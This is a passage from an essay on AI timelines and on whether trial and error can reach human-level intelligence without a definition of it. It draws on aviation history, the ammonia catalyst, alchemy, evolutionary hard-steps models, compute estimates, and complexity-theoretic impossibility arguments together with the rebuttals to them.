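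Benson-Tilsen also thinks people infer too much from what language models can do. When a person talks sensibly about a branch of mathematics, we can infer that she could recognise its structures in an unfamiliar setting or adapt them to a new purpose. He says this inference fails for language models because they have learned from so much text written by people who understood what they were writing about. He compares the models to search engines. Someone who didn't know how a search engine worked might be amazed that her computer could suddenly produce excellent poems.

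### The exchange with Demski

In 2025 Benson-Tilsen debated these views with Abram Demski, another researcher worried about AI risks, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* At the start, Demski gave about a 50% chance that a general intelligence able to improve itself rapidly would exist by 2029. Such a system would be well beyond human level, but the question of whether ideas are missing also applies to human-level AI.

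Demski first argued that successive models had written like schoolchildren, then undergraduates, then graduate students, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped improving at about human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because the models learn from what people write. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

Demski then argued that changes in training had been raising the limit on what models can do. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people supply plenty of examples of. If its makers also train it on people's ratings of its answers, the limit becomes what people can recognise as good, which is often more than they can write themselves. From 2024, companies were also training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, where the limit is whatever anyone can test. He saw two big changes of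 method in four years and expected more when the current methods reached their limits.

Someone who attended an earlier live debate between them had compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Each time a critic names a weakness in language models, Demski suggests a fix, but sooner or later there will be a weakness that nobody has thought of. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can play with "infinite retries". If a fix fails, they try another, so they don't need a theory that anticipates every weakness. This is probably the best short statement of the case for iteration. To rebut it, a critic has to find a weakness that no feasible series of attempts would remove.

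Benson-Tilsen thinks creativity will remain a weakness of AI for at least the next several years. He says most people never have the kind of ideas that are missing, so giving researchers ten times as much free time won't produce those ideas ten times as fast. He gave the work that companies like OpenAI were doing less than a 4% chance of leading to general intelligence by 2030. Demski answered that AI research has lacked implementation more than ideas. A professor's plan might take students thirty years to carry out. If AI cut that to a few weeks, people could try all the neglected plans and see which ones work, even if the AI itself weren't creative.

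Much of the disagreement was about whether a model can learn creative thinking from the material available. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that mathematicians publish their proofs and leave out the false starts, so the process of discovery is mostly missing from the text. He also contrasted training with evolution. Natural selection acts on whole lives, so a genetic change that improves a person's thinking over twenty years can spread. Training mostly rewards success at short tasks, and researchers choose their designs largely from small experiments. In terms of the hidden string, he was claiming that the score leaves out some of the bits. Demski agreed, but he still expected models to acquire some of the relevant habits by practicing on problems, and thought they already had a little creativity that would grow.

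By the end his estimate had fallen to about 30%. He had also said he would give success by 2030 less than a 10% chance if the only change were larger training runs. So he was relying on new ideas as well, though he expected them to be easier to find. Neither man thought people would be unable to build a general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen expected them to do it about a million times faster than evolution did.

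### What would change their minds?

Benson-Tilsen doubted that within a few years language models would, unaided, do insightful science or come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of their colleagues. He also doubted that a model trained on at most about ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age forty would match the best models of the time. He said elsewhere that this last result would surprise and worry him but wouldn't necessarily show that general intelligence was close. A stream of good new concepts would be much stronger evidence. A proof of a hard theorem wouldn't automatically qualify, because a prover can sometimes succeed with concepts that other people invented.

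Demski worried that "creative" would come to mean whatever machines couldn't yet do. He had some reason to worry, since Benson-Tilsen argues that when a model does something impressive, we should partly conclude that the task needed less intelligence than we thought. That is sensible after one surprise, but someone who responded to every surprise this way could never lose the argument. Benson-Tilsen gives people a way to hold him to his view by naming achievements in advance. His descriptions of them aren't precise enough to settle a bet, but he argues that people rightly rely on judgements they can't spell out, as courts do when they infer what a defendant intended. A critic who reasons like this can't also insist that AI researchers define their target before they start.

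The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year, or roughly 160 over four years. Demski thought that limits on money and electricity would end this growth by about 2030. If nothing extraordinary had happened by then, he would count that as evidence against the whole approach of training large neural networks.

A commenter on the exchange thought language models were bad at acting over long periods, citing one that had made terrible decisions while running a vending machine. He said he would change his mind if models could complete realistic programming tasks that take a skilled person more than 8 to 16 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* has since reported large gains on long software tasks, but specifically on those that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

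Those gains do little to show whether Demski or Benson-Tilsen is right, since Demski expected models to improve at whatever people can test and Benson-Tilsen expected them to improve first at tasks with clear feedback. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* describes a possibility in which language models never become generally intelligent but still take over the research that improves them, which would fit Demski's argument about implementation. Benson-Tilsen would then ask whether that research was producing new concepts or only faster versions of the old ones.

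## Has trial and error reached undefined targets before?

The search Demski and Benson-Tilsen were arguing about isn't over, but some finished searches give a better idea of what trial and error can do without a definition. One of the best documented concerned how an aeroplane feels to its pilot. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, described it in *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable* (Invention & Technology, 1988) and in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990).

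### What pilots wanted from an aeroplane

In the early years of flight, pilots could tell that an aeroplane handled badly, but nobody could specify good handling. People didn't even agree on whether an aeroplane should be stable, meaning that it returns to steady flight by itself after a gust disturbs it. The more stable an aeroplane is, the harder it is to make it change direction, and people can control vehicles that aren't stable, as children do when they ride bicycles.

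Many European designers had a clearer idea than the Wright brothers of what an aeroplane should be like, but it misled them. They decided too early that it should be stable, because they had experimented mostly with models, which have no pilot and can't fly well unless they are stable, and because they thought of the aeroplane as a car with wings. Vincenti says that this preoccupation with stability made them overlook problems of control and held back their first attempts at piloted flight. The Wright brothers worked on control instead, and the aeroplane they flew in 1903 was unstable.

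Engineers could soon measure a design's stability in a wind tunnel, but they couldn't use one to find out how much stability was desirable, and for years nobody knew. Several successful aircraft of the First World War, including the Sopwith Camel, were unstable. In 1921, after two years of flight tests, the engineer Frederick Norton and the test pilot Eddie Allen reported that pilots generally couldn't tell a stable machine from an unstable one. By 1935 engineers thought the need for stability was obvious. The target had changed during the search, and Vincenti's explanation is that the pilot's job had changed. Flights had become longer and more tiring, landings were faster, and pilots now flew blind through cloud or took a hand off the controls to work the radio.

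A designer still cannot measure "stable, but not too stable". The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the predecessor of NASA, took more than twenty years to turn that description into numbers. In *Preliminary Report on Free Flight Tests*, Warner and Norton described flights made with two training aeroplanes in the summer of 1919, partly to study the forces a pilot had to apply to the controls. Much of the early effort went into learning how to take measurements. For example, Warner and Norton had to time the aeroplanes over a 5,600-foot course to find the errors in their airspeed meters.

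In the 1930s Edward Warner, who was advising on the design of the DC-4 airliner, asked airline pilots, engineers and researchers what they wanted from an aeroplane and how to test for it. NACA staff turned the answers into a list of measurable requirements and tested it on a small Stinson aeroplane in 1937. Soulé (1940), in *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, admitted that most of the numbers on the list were unreliable, because nobody had enough data on what made an aeroplane satisfactory. Under one requirement, when the pilot let go of the elevator control, each cycle of the aeroplane's slow rise and fall had to last at least 40 seconds, and the swings had to shrink to a fifth of their size within four cycles. The Stinson's cycles were shorter than 40 seconds at every speed up to 140 miles an hour.

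Robert Gilruth and his colleagues then measured 16 aeroplanes of different types and compared the results with pilots' opinions. Gilruth reported in *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* that the slow rise and fall did not correlate with how well pilots could fly an aeroplane, so he dropped that requirement. A quicker oscillation did matter, because gusts set it off and it made rough air worse, so he required it to disappear within one cycle.

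Gilruth also set limits on how hard a pilot should have to pull to make a tight turn. Engineers measure the tightness of a turn in g, where 1 g is the pilot's ordinary weight. Fighter pilots thought anything above 6 pounds of pull per g was heavy, whereas bomber and transport pilots would accept up to 50. If the control was too light, a pilot might break the aeroplane by accident, so Gilruth required a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the greatest load the aeroplane was allowed to bear. For a fighter with a limit of 9 g, that is about 4 pounds per g. Going from level flight at 1 g to a turn at 5 g in such a fighter should therefore take between 16 and 24 pounds. Designers could aim for that range, which nobody could have specified in 1919. Tests of wartime fighters such as the Hurricane and the Spitfire later confirmed most of Gilruth's requirements, as the NACA engineer W. Hewitt Phillips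 recalled in *Journey in Aeronautical Research*.

Pilots judged aeroplanes for decades without a definition of a good one, and designers built some good aeroplanes by relying on that judgement. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that people must define a target to judge how near they are to it. The definition came last, and engineers found it by trial and error too. They guessed which measurements mattered, checked them against pilots' opinions, and threw out the ones that didn't fit.

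AI researchers are in a worse position than Gilruth was. He had 16 finished aeroplanes to compare, and a pilot could fly one and give an opinion the same afternoon. AI researchers would need some machines that everyone agreed had human-level intelligence before they could use the same method to find out which measurements correlate with it.

The definition didn't last, either. Engineers now design some fighters to be aerodynamically unstable so that they respond faster, and computers adjust the control surfaces to make them feel stable to the pilot. Pilots still want much the same thing from an aircraft, but aerodynamic stability stopped being a good proxy for it when the technology changed.

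### Thousands of catalysts

The search for a way to make ammonia, the raw material of most artificial fertiliser, had a clearly defined target from the start. Fritz Haber had shown how to make it from nitrogen and hydrogen in a laboratory. His best catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, was osmium, which was too scarce and expensive for a factory. In 1909 Alwin Mittasch, a chemist at the German company BASF, began looking for a cheaper catalyst.

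Anyone could say what he was looking for, and the test was simple. His team passed the gases over a sample at high temperature and pressure and measured how much ammonia came out. The yield was also a very good measure of progress. But the chemists had no theory that could predict which substances would work.

Accounts differ on how many trials BASF needed. *Alwin Mittasch*, in the German school encyclopedia Lernhelfer, gives 20,000 trials of more than 3,000 catalysts, while another biography with the same title gives 10,000. The counts may end at different dates, because BASF went on testing after it had a good catalyst. Even 10,000 trials was a very large number for the time.

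Mittasch had a guess to guide the search, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mittasch, Alwin*. He assumed that the metal briefly combined with nitrogen during the reaction, and he remembered from earlier work that certain oxides helped metals do this. The team also got lucky when a sample of Swedish iron ore worked much better than pure iron, which suggested that the impurities mattered. They settled on iron with small amounts of aluminium and potassium oxides. The first factory opened in 1913, and manufacturers still use almost the same mixture.

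Chemists are still working out why the ammonia catalyst works so well. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) describes research showing that the added oxides form cement-like materials that hold the catalyst's porous structure together, and that a finely dispersed form of potassium determines how fast the reaction runs. By then, farmers had been using fertiliser made with the catalyst for more than a century. Deutsch's rule, that people must understand how something works before they can make it, clearly isn't a general rule of technology, though he could say he meant it only for minds.

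The ammonia example is a weaker reply to the steering argument, because Mittasch knew what he wanted, could measure how close he was, and could run each trial on a few grams of material. Someone who thinks AI researchers have no trustworthy measure of progress can accept this account of the ammonia work without changing her mind.

### Lead into gold

Alchemists also had a clear target. Many wanted to turn lead or another cheap metal into gold, and they had good tests for gold because goldsmiths had been catching forgeries since antiquity. People tried for well over a thousand years. Brooks, whom AI Impacts quotes, cites this history as a warning, since chemistry took millennia despite the lure of gold and we still can't make gold from lead "in any meaningful way".

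Nothing an alchemist could do would have turned lead into gold. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79. Heating, dissolving and mixing change how atoms join together, but not their nuclei. Many alchemists thought, wrongly but reasonably for their time, that all metals were mixtures of the same few ingredients in different proportions. If that had been true, they could have made gold by adjusting the proportions.

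Alchemists also had a misleading signal of progress. Heating copper with zinc ore turns the copper yellow, so an alchemist who judged by colour would have thought he was getting closer to gold, although the product, brass, is no closer to gold than copper is.

Physicists have since turned lead into gold. In 2025 the ALICE collaboration at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that lead nuclei passing very close to one another at nearly the speed of light sometimes lose exactly three protons and become gold. Several years of experiments produced about 29 trillionths of a gram. The people who made this possible were studying the atom, not trying to get rich, as Lehman and Stanley would have predicted. The alchemists also found valuable things by accident. For example, Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus in 1669 while looking for the philosopher's stone in urine.

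### What separates the cases?

| | Definition at the start | Good progress signal | Available methods could reach it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying qualities | No | Yes, pilots' opinions | Yes | Success |
| Ammonia catalyst | Yes | Yes, yield of ammonia | Yes | Success |
| Gold from lead | Yes | No | No | Failure |

In these three cases, success was associated with having a good progress signal and methods that could reach the target, but not with having a definition of the target. This is consistent with the hidden string example, though three cases are far too few to prove anything.

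The last condition is hard to check in advance, because people usually learn whether their methods could reach a target only by reaching it or by discovering something much deeper. Nobody in 1600 could have explained why alchemy was hopeless. The history doesn't show whether language models are more like alchemy, as a critic might argue, or more like Mittasch's iron, as an optimist might.

For critics, though, alchemy is a better warning than the steering argument. Clever people spent centuries on methods that would never work, while seeing what looked like progress. Their goal was well defined, so their failure is a warning about choosing methods rather than about lacking a definition.

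### Which searches get remembered

Histories of invention can make searches for undefined targets look more successful than they are, because people write books about the aeroplane and the ammonia process but rarely about an inventor who spent thirty years on something that never worked. If 1,000 groups looked for something they couldn't define and 20 found it, the success rate would be 2%. But if historians described 18 of the successes and two of the failures, a reader would think it was 90%.

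One genuine success is enough to refute the claim that nobody can steer research toward a target without defining it, however many failures we have forgotten. But nobody has counted how often searches for undefined targets fail, and we would need to know that to show that the search for human-level AI will probably succeed.

Failures would be hard to count, because a search that seems to have failed may later succeed. Heavier-than-air flight looked like a failure in 1900 and succeeded three years later. Pessimists also choose their examples, so Brooks's list is no more a random sample than the optimist's. It includes gravitational waves, which physicists first detected 99 years after Einstein predicted them, and controlled fusion, which Brooks says has been forty years away for well over sixty years. In 2018 he suspected that human-level AI would be harder than anything on the list and would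 take hundreds of years. The list is also odd evidence for the steering argument, which is about undefined targets, because physicists knew what a gravitational wave was.

When a target is undefined, people can also decide afterwards that wherever they ended up was the target. If pilots had grown used to whatever designers gave them, engineers could have measured those aeroplanes and called the result good handling. Something like this probably happened to a small extent. But pilots complained about particular aeroplanes before anyone had numbers, and the numbers had to match those complaints, so engineers couldn't call just any result a success. Vincenti similarly warns that invention tends to look more orderly and deliberate in hindsight than it was.

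### Evolution had no definition either

Over several billion years, evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, though nobody had defined intelligence or was measuring progress toward it. Genes change at random, and a change spreads if it helps its carriers leave more descendants.

The philosopher David Chalmers drew an optimistic conclusion from this in *The Singularity* (2010). In outline, the argument is:

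1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI, and probably before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The reason for the second premise is that people can plan and learn from textbooks, and evolution can't. Turing had similar hopes when he compared an experimenter's judgement with natural selection. Even so, Chalmers didn't recommend confidence about dates. AI Impacts quotes him from the same essay as saying that every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult, and that pioneers of programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all made optimistic predictions that failed.

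Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, without a definition of it. This is strong evidence against the most extreme conclusion that critics draw, that trial and error can't produce human-level intelligence unless someone defines it first. A critic could reply that trial and error works for brains but not for computers, but that would be an objection to using computers rather than to working without a definition.

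Evolution produced intelligence without aiming for it, though. It selected only for reproduction, and bacteria reproduce very well without being able to think. Intelligence arose in one small branch of the tree of life. So evolution shows that a search can reach intelligence without a definition of it, but not that people trying to reach it can tell whether they are getting closer. It also doesn't show how much luck was involved.

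### Any observer would find the same

Suppose intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten. The people who live on such a planet will look into their past and find that intelligence evolved there. Now suppose it evolves on only one in a million. The people on that planet will find exactly the same thing, because nobody lives on the other 999,999 to report otherwise. In symbols,

P(observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet | easy) = P(the same | hard) = 1

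Intelligence may have evolved only because there were countless planets where it could happen, so the fact that it evolved here can't by itself show that it was easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this objection in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), and it is a serious problem for the simple version of Chalmers's argument.

What to conclude instead depends on a disputed question in philosophy. According to the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. If the universe is big enough to contain observers either way, they all find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so finding the same gives her no reason to prefer "easy" to "hard". According to the self-indication assumption, she should also favour theories on which more observers exist. In the example, there would be 100,000 times as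 many inhabited planets if intelligence were easy, so she should favour "easy" by that factor. This supports the optimist's case, but the same assumption has the strange consequence that she should prefer any theory with more observers before she has looked at any evidence.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore turned to other animals for evidence that depends less on this choice. Octopuses can solve puzzles, and their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Crows make tools. We would be here whether or not octopuses and crows were clever, so observers weren't bound to find them clever. Their cleverness suggests that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system doesn't take astonishing luck. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument survives largely intact.

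However, octopuses and other clever animals don't have human-level intelligence, so we can learn little from them about how evolution got from clever animals to people. That last stretch may be the part AI researchers most need to know about.

### Were there hard steps?

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that evolution was very unlikely to produce people. People appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun will make the Earth too hot for us in roughly another billion. There is no obvious reason why evolution should take about as long as a planet stays habitable. If it were usually much quicker, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. Carter explained the coincidence by proposing that evolution usually needs far longer than any planet stays habitable, so on the few planets where it succeeds, it tends to do so only just in time.

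On his model, evolution has to pass several hard steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet's whole lifetime. The origin of life is a common candidate, and so is the origin of complex cells. Suppose there are n steps in sequence, each with an average waiting time τ that is much longer than the time available, T. The chance of passing all of them in time is roughly

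P ≈ (T/τ)ⁿ / n!

If five steps each take 50 billion years on average and a planet has 5.5 billion years, fewer than one planet in seven million would complete all five. For planets that do, the model predicts that the last step comes on average after n/(n + 1) of the available time, where n is the number of steps. Humans appeared after about 4.5 of 5.5 billion years, or 82%, which fits four or five hard steps.

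Daniel Mills and colleagues argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) that there may have been no hard steps. Animals like us couldn't live on the early Earth because the air had too little oxygen. In their account, evolution depended on changes to the planet and moved fairly quickly each time conditions allowed. That would explain our late arrival without invoking special luck.

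They also question the usual evidence that some steps were hard, which is that each seems to have happened only once. Perhaps a step happened several times, but the other lineages died out without leaving a trace. Or perhaps the first lineage to make a step took the available opportunities, leaving none for a second. This doesn't prove that the steps were easy, but it means we can't infer that they were hard just from when humans appeared.

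Even if Carter was right, the consequences for AI are less bad than they look, because researchers start with working computers and don't have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. A hard step would be a problem for them only if it came late, in the development of thinking.

A step can also be hard for evolution and easy for engineers, such as making a wheel. No large animal has evolved wheels, probably because a half-made wheel is useless and a living one would need blood vessels running through the axle. Conversely, living things heal themselves and reproduce, but nobody has built a machine that can do both. How hard something was for evolution is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for researchers, which weakens both the optimist's argument and the pessimist's.

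### What evolution's search cost

Evolution might also have succeeded only because it could waste an enormous amount of effort. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary past performed about 10^41 operations in total. A constant population of 10^21 tiny worm-like animals, each performing 10,000 operations a second, would reach a total of about that size in a billion years.

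By comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated that the company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. That was among the largest training runs whose size outsiders could estimate. Companies have become reluctant to publish such figures, but even a run a hundred times as large as Grok 4's would use less than a trillionth of Cotra's figure. If training runs kept growing at their recent rate, they would reach it around 2050, and Demski doesn't expect the growth to last nearly that long.

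So nobody is going to repeat evolution by brute force soon. There are several reasons to think that researchers could manage with much less:

- Evolution spent most of its effort on other things. A worm that resists a parasite leaves more descendants than one that learns slightly faster.
- It learns very little from each trial. An animal may live for years, and all that natural selection registers is how many offspring it left, which may have depended on the weather. Gradient descent works out a useful direction for every parameter at each step.
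- Researchers can try things out cheaply before they build them. The Wright brothers tested wings in a wind tunnel, whereas French experimenters, who did less theoretical work, had to learn mostly from flights.
- Language models learn from what people have written, so they start from the products of an intelligence that evolution had to produce from nothing.

However, Cotra's figure counts only the computation inside animals' nervous systems. Those animals evolved in a world that already existed, full of food, rivals and weather. If human-level intelligence develops only in a world that rich, researchers who train machines in a simulation may need additional computation to simulate the world. Cotra gave the evolution estimate a weight of only about 10% in her forecast, alongside several estimates that require much less computation.

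The lowest estimate was based on a single human life. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a mid-range guess, a thirty-year-old's brain has performed about 10^24. Grok 4's training used around 500 times that. But evolution had already shaped that brain before birth, and nobody knows how much of the 10^41 operations it would take to replace that head start.

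## Is there a proof that learning from data cannot get there?

Comparisons with evolution and the brain rest on the assumption that enough computation would produce a human-level machine. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that no practicable amount would. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has everything that researchers lack according to the steering argument: an exact target, flawless data about it, and the use of any learning method that anyone will ever invent. They conclude that Ingenia would still fail to build the machine, because the computation required grows astronomically as the situations the machine must handle become more complicated.

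### Easy to check, hard to solve

Suppose someone has a list of 100 numbers, each up to thirty digits long, and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly a given total. A computer can check any one selection at once by adding. Finding a selection that works may be much harder, because there are 2^100 possible selections.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of those that are also quick to solve. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. With a cube, doubling the size multiplies the work by eight, whereas a method that tries every selection from a list of numbers takes twice as long for each number added. A problem is intractable if no quick method can solve it.

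If every problem in NP has a quick method that nobody has noticed, then P equals NP, and computers could easily break the best encryption and find proofs of theorems (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most theorists think that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. The problem was still open in June 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) discussed whether AI might change that.

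A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would provide a quick method for everything in NP. The problem about adding numbers is NP-hard. Researchers usually establish this by reduction, which means showing how to solve one problem with a method for another. For example, a machine that can square numbers, add, subtract and divide by four can also multiply, because

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

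You can multiply two numbers by squaring their sum and their difference, subtracting the second square from the first, and dividing by four. For 7 × 5, that gives (144 − 4) / 4 = 35. So if somebody proved that multiplying was intractable, squaring would have to be intractable too.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

Ingenia wants a program that behaves as people do. The data are drawn from a probability distribution D, and each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia can draw as many pairs as time allows, and none contains an error.

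Van Rooij and colleagues write each situation s as a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might display in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no larger than a limit K set by the available memory, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is what random choice would achieve. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might display two of them in each situation, a program that picks at random will look human 25% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With 100-bit situations and a margin of 1/n², a score of 25.01% is enough. The method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

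Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that thinking is a kind of computation, so a suitable program exists, and they allow that it may run quickly. In their argument, the only difficulty is finding it.

### The reduction

The proof relies on the difficulty of a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some efficient program of size k or less predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. She has to say which is true.

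Although these possibilities are far apart, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that distinguishing them is intractable. They derive this from Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 paper *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, which settled a long-standing question by proving that learning efficient programs from examples is NP-hard. The proof uses reductions that may make random choices.

The argument then goes as follows:

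1. Suppose that some method M carries out Ingenia's task quickly.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M on some of the labelled strings to get a program.
4. Test the program on new strings and count how many labels it gets right.
5. Repeat this many times and keep the program that does best.
6. If it clearly beats a coin, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

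If a perfect program exists, M will probably find a program that beats a coin within a reasonable number of attempts. If no program of size k beats a coin, M can't produce one, because its programs are no larger than k. Either way the answer is almost certainly right, so M would give a quick solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. If the usual assumptions about NP are correct, that problem is intractable, so M can't exist.

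The reduction needs the limit on size because in the "chance" case a much larger program might still do better than a coin flip, and then she couldn't tell from a good score which case she was in. So the reduction doesn't cover an engineer who can use a program much bigger than the smallest one that works.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations, however impressive it seems. They apply the argument to single abilities such as language and perception as well as to whole minds. They also say that building the abilities one at a time wouldn't avoid the problem, because combining them quickly would amount to solving the whole task quickly.

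### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof changes the meaning of D. It starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method that learns how people behave may be useless on the arbitrary strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, and then the reduction can't use it.

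To show that the proof was flawed, Guerzhoy substituted another task. The proof would work equally well if D were described as the distribution of photographs and labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It would then imply that nobody can train a program to classify those photographs, but researchers did so in 2012. It could also be used to show that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

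The problem about adding numbers illustrates the error. It is easy to solve if the 100 numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each double the one before. To make 21, you take the largest number that fits, which is 16, then the largest that fits into the remaining 5, which is 4, and then 1. The same steps work for any total up to the sum of the whole list. The general problem is still NP-hard, because NP-hardness means only that no quick method works for every list. Guerzhoy gives a similar example from logic.

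Human behaviour is a particular case too, and it has a lot of structure. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and speakers mostly use real words. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that the distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn. They showed only that some distributions are, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

This gap also undermines their claim that Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's. Perfect data make it easier, but having to cope with every possible distribution makes it harder, so the result doesn't set a lower limit on how hard the real task is.

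The theorem is supposed to cover language and every method of learning, so it also has trouble accounting for children, who learn to talk from a sample of what other people say. The natural explanation is that evolution has prepared their brains for the kind of thing people say. If so, a suitably prepared learner can succeed, and the theorem doesn't show that engineers can't prepare one.

### When structure doesn't help

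Suppose someone secretly chooses some positions in a 100-bit string. She labels each string "odd" or "even" by how many 1s it has in those positions, and a learner has to predict the labels. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a theorem that methods based on gradient descent almost never learn the rule in a reasonable time when the positions are chosen at random and the strings are long.

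As with the combination lock, a learner that is wrong about just one position gets no sign that it is close, because it predicts the label correctly only half the time, no better than guessing. But a mathematician who knew what sort of rule to expect could treat each labelled string as an equation, and could usually find every secret position from slightly more than 100 strings.

A popular learning method can fail to learn a rule that takes one sentence to state, even though another method learns it easily. Guerzhoy's objection invalidates the proof, but human thinking may still contain important patterns that today's training methods are bad at finding. He says that he hasn't proved the opposite claim and that people may never discover a learning method suited to the task.

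### Attempts to save the proof

Van Rooij had pointed out that the proof only allows a D that a computer can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this still admits distributions that look nothing like human behaviour, including ones that produce strings of gibberish.

A defender might say instead that people can carry out any procedure they are given, so human behaviour includes every kind of pattern. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because human memory is too limited. When they use pen and paper, the data could include their written steps, which could make learning easier. Without those steps, a task can be impossible to learn for reasons that tell us little about whether a machine can think. For example, nobody could learn to predict the output of a person who enciphers messages with a secret random key.

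A successful repair would also need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, because nobody can prove that a distribution is hard to learn without specifying it. The steering argument depends on the lack of such a description, so critics can't easily use both arguments at once.

Even a repaired theorem would be about imitation, because Ingenia's program succeeds when it does what a person might do. But human-level AI only has to perform about as well as people. A chess program that finds excellent moves that no human would consider fails Ingenia's test in those positions, though it plays better than any person.

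Van Rooij and Guest still hold their general position. Radboud University reports that in more recent work they warn against trying to automate cognitive science. Its report compares AI models with tide tables, which people used long before they knew what caused the tides. That is a good reason not to mistake prediction for explanation. But tide tables predict the tides, whereas the theorem was supposed to show that learned models can't predict human behaviour even slightly better than chance.

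Later work supports Guerzhoy's diagnosis. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they appeal to, such as intractability or a failure to learn. It finds that even the arguments that can be stated formally are far from proven, often because the science of human thinking isn't developed enough or because the theorem covers only the worst case. Hirahara and Nanashima make a related point in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* about a standard theory of learning. The theory requires a learner to cope with every function in a class and every distribution of examples, which is much stricter than requiring success on one task.

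Van Rooij and colleagues still have a sensible point about people who call human-level AI inevitable. Anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a reason to think it will finish in time, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that it will.

### Are minds too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also argue that nobody can build human-level AI, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Whereas van Rooij and colleagues give Ingenia a distribution to sample from, Landgrebe and Smith deny that an adequate one exists. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument, which is roughly this:

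1. Building a machine with human-level intelligence requires software that emulates the human brain and the thinking it does.
2. Such software needs a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems well enough to predict them.
4. So nobody can build the machine.

They use "complex system" to mean, among other things, a system whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two and can't be averaged over time without losing information. Conversation is a good example, because what a person says next may depend on a joke from last summer, and no collection of past conversations covers everything that might come up.

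Rapaport, who works on AI and philosophy at the same university as Smith, thinks they have shown only that present mathematics can't model complex systems. They write that such systems don't meet the conditions for any "known type of mathematical model", but a proof of impossibility would also have to cover unknown types. He adds that they define complex systems in a way that nearly guarantees their conclusion, and that a book they cite on the subject describes such systems as algorithmic.

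He also asks why the model must be so accurate. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. Similarly, people can hold a conversation even though nobody can predict exactly what a friend will say.

The first premise is probably the weakest. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing how it works in detail, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. A pocket calculator gets the same answers as an accountant without copying her brain. Rapaport says that most AI researchers aim to simulate, and that there is no standard brain to copy anyway. People's abilities vary, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

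Landgrebe and Smith could still be right that statistical learning from past data will miss things people handle easily. That would be an empirical limit on a method, which researchers would find by testing machines in unfamiliar situations.

### Can anyone certify general intelligence?

The results in *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) instead concern how people define and verify general intelligence. Majumdar doesn't deny that systems are becoming more capable.

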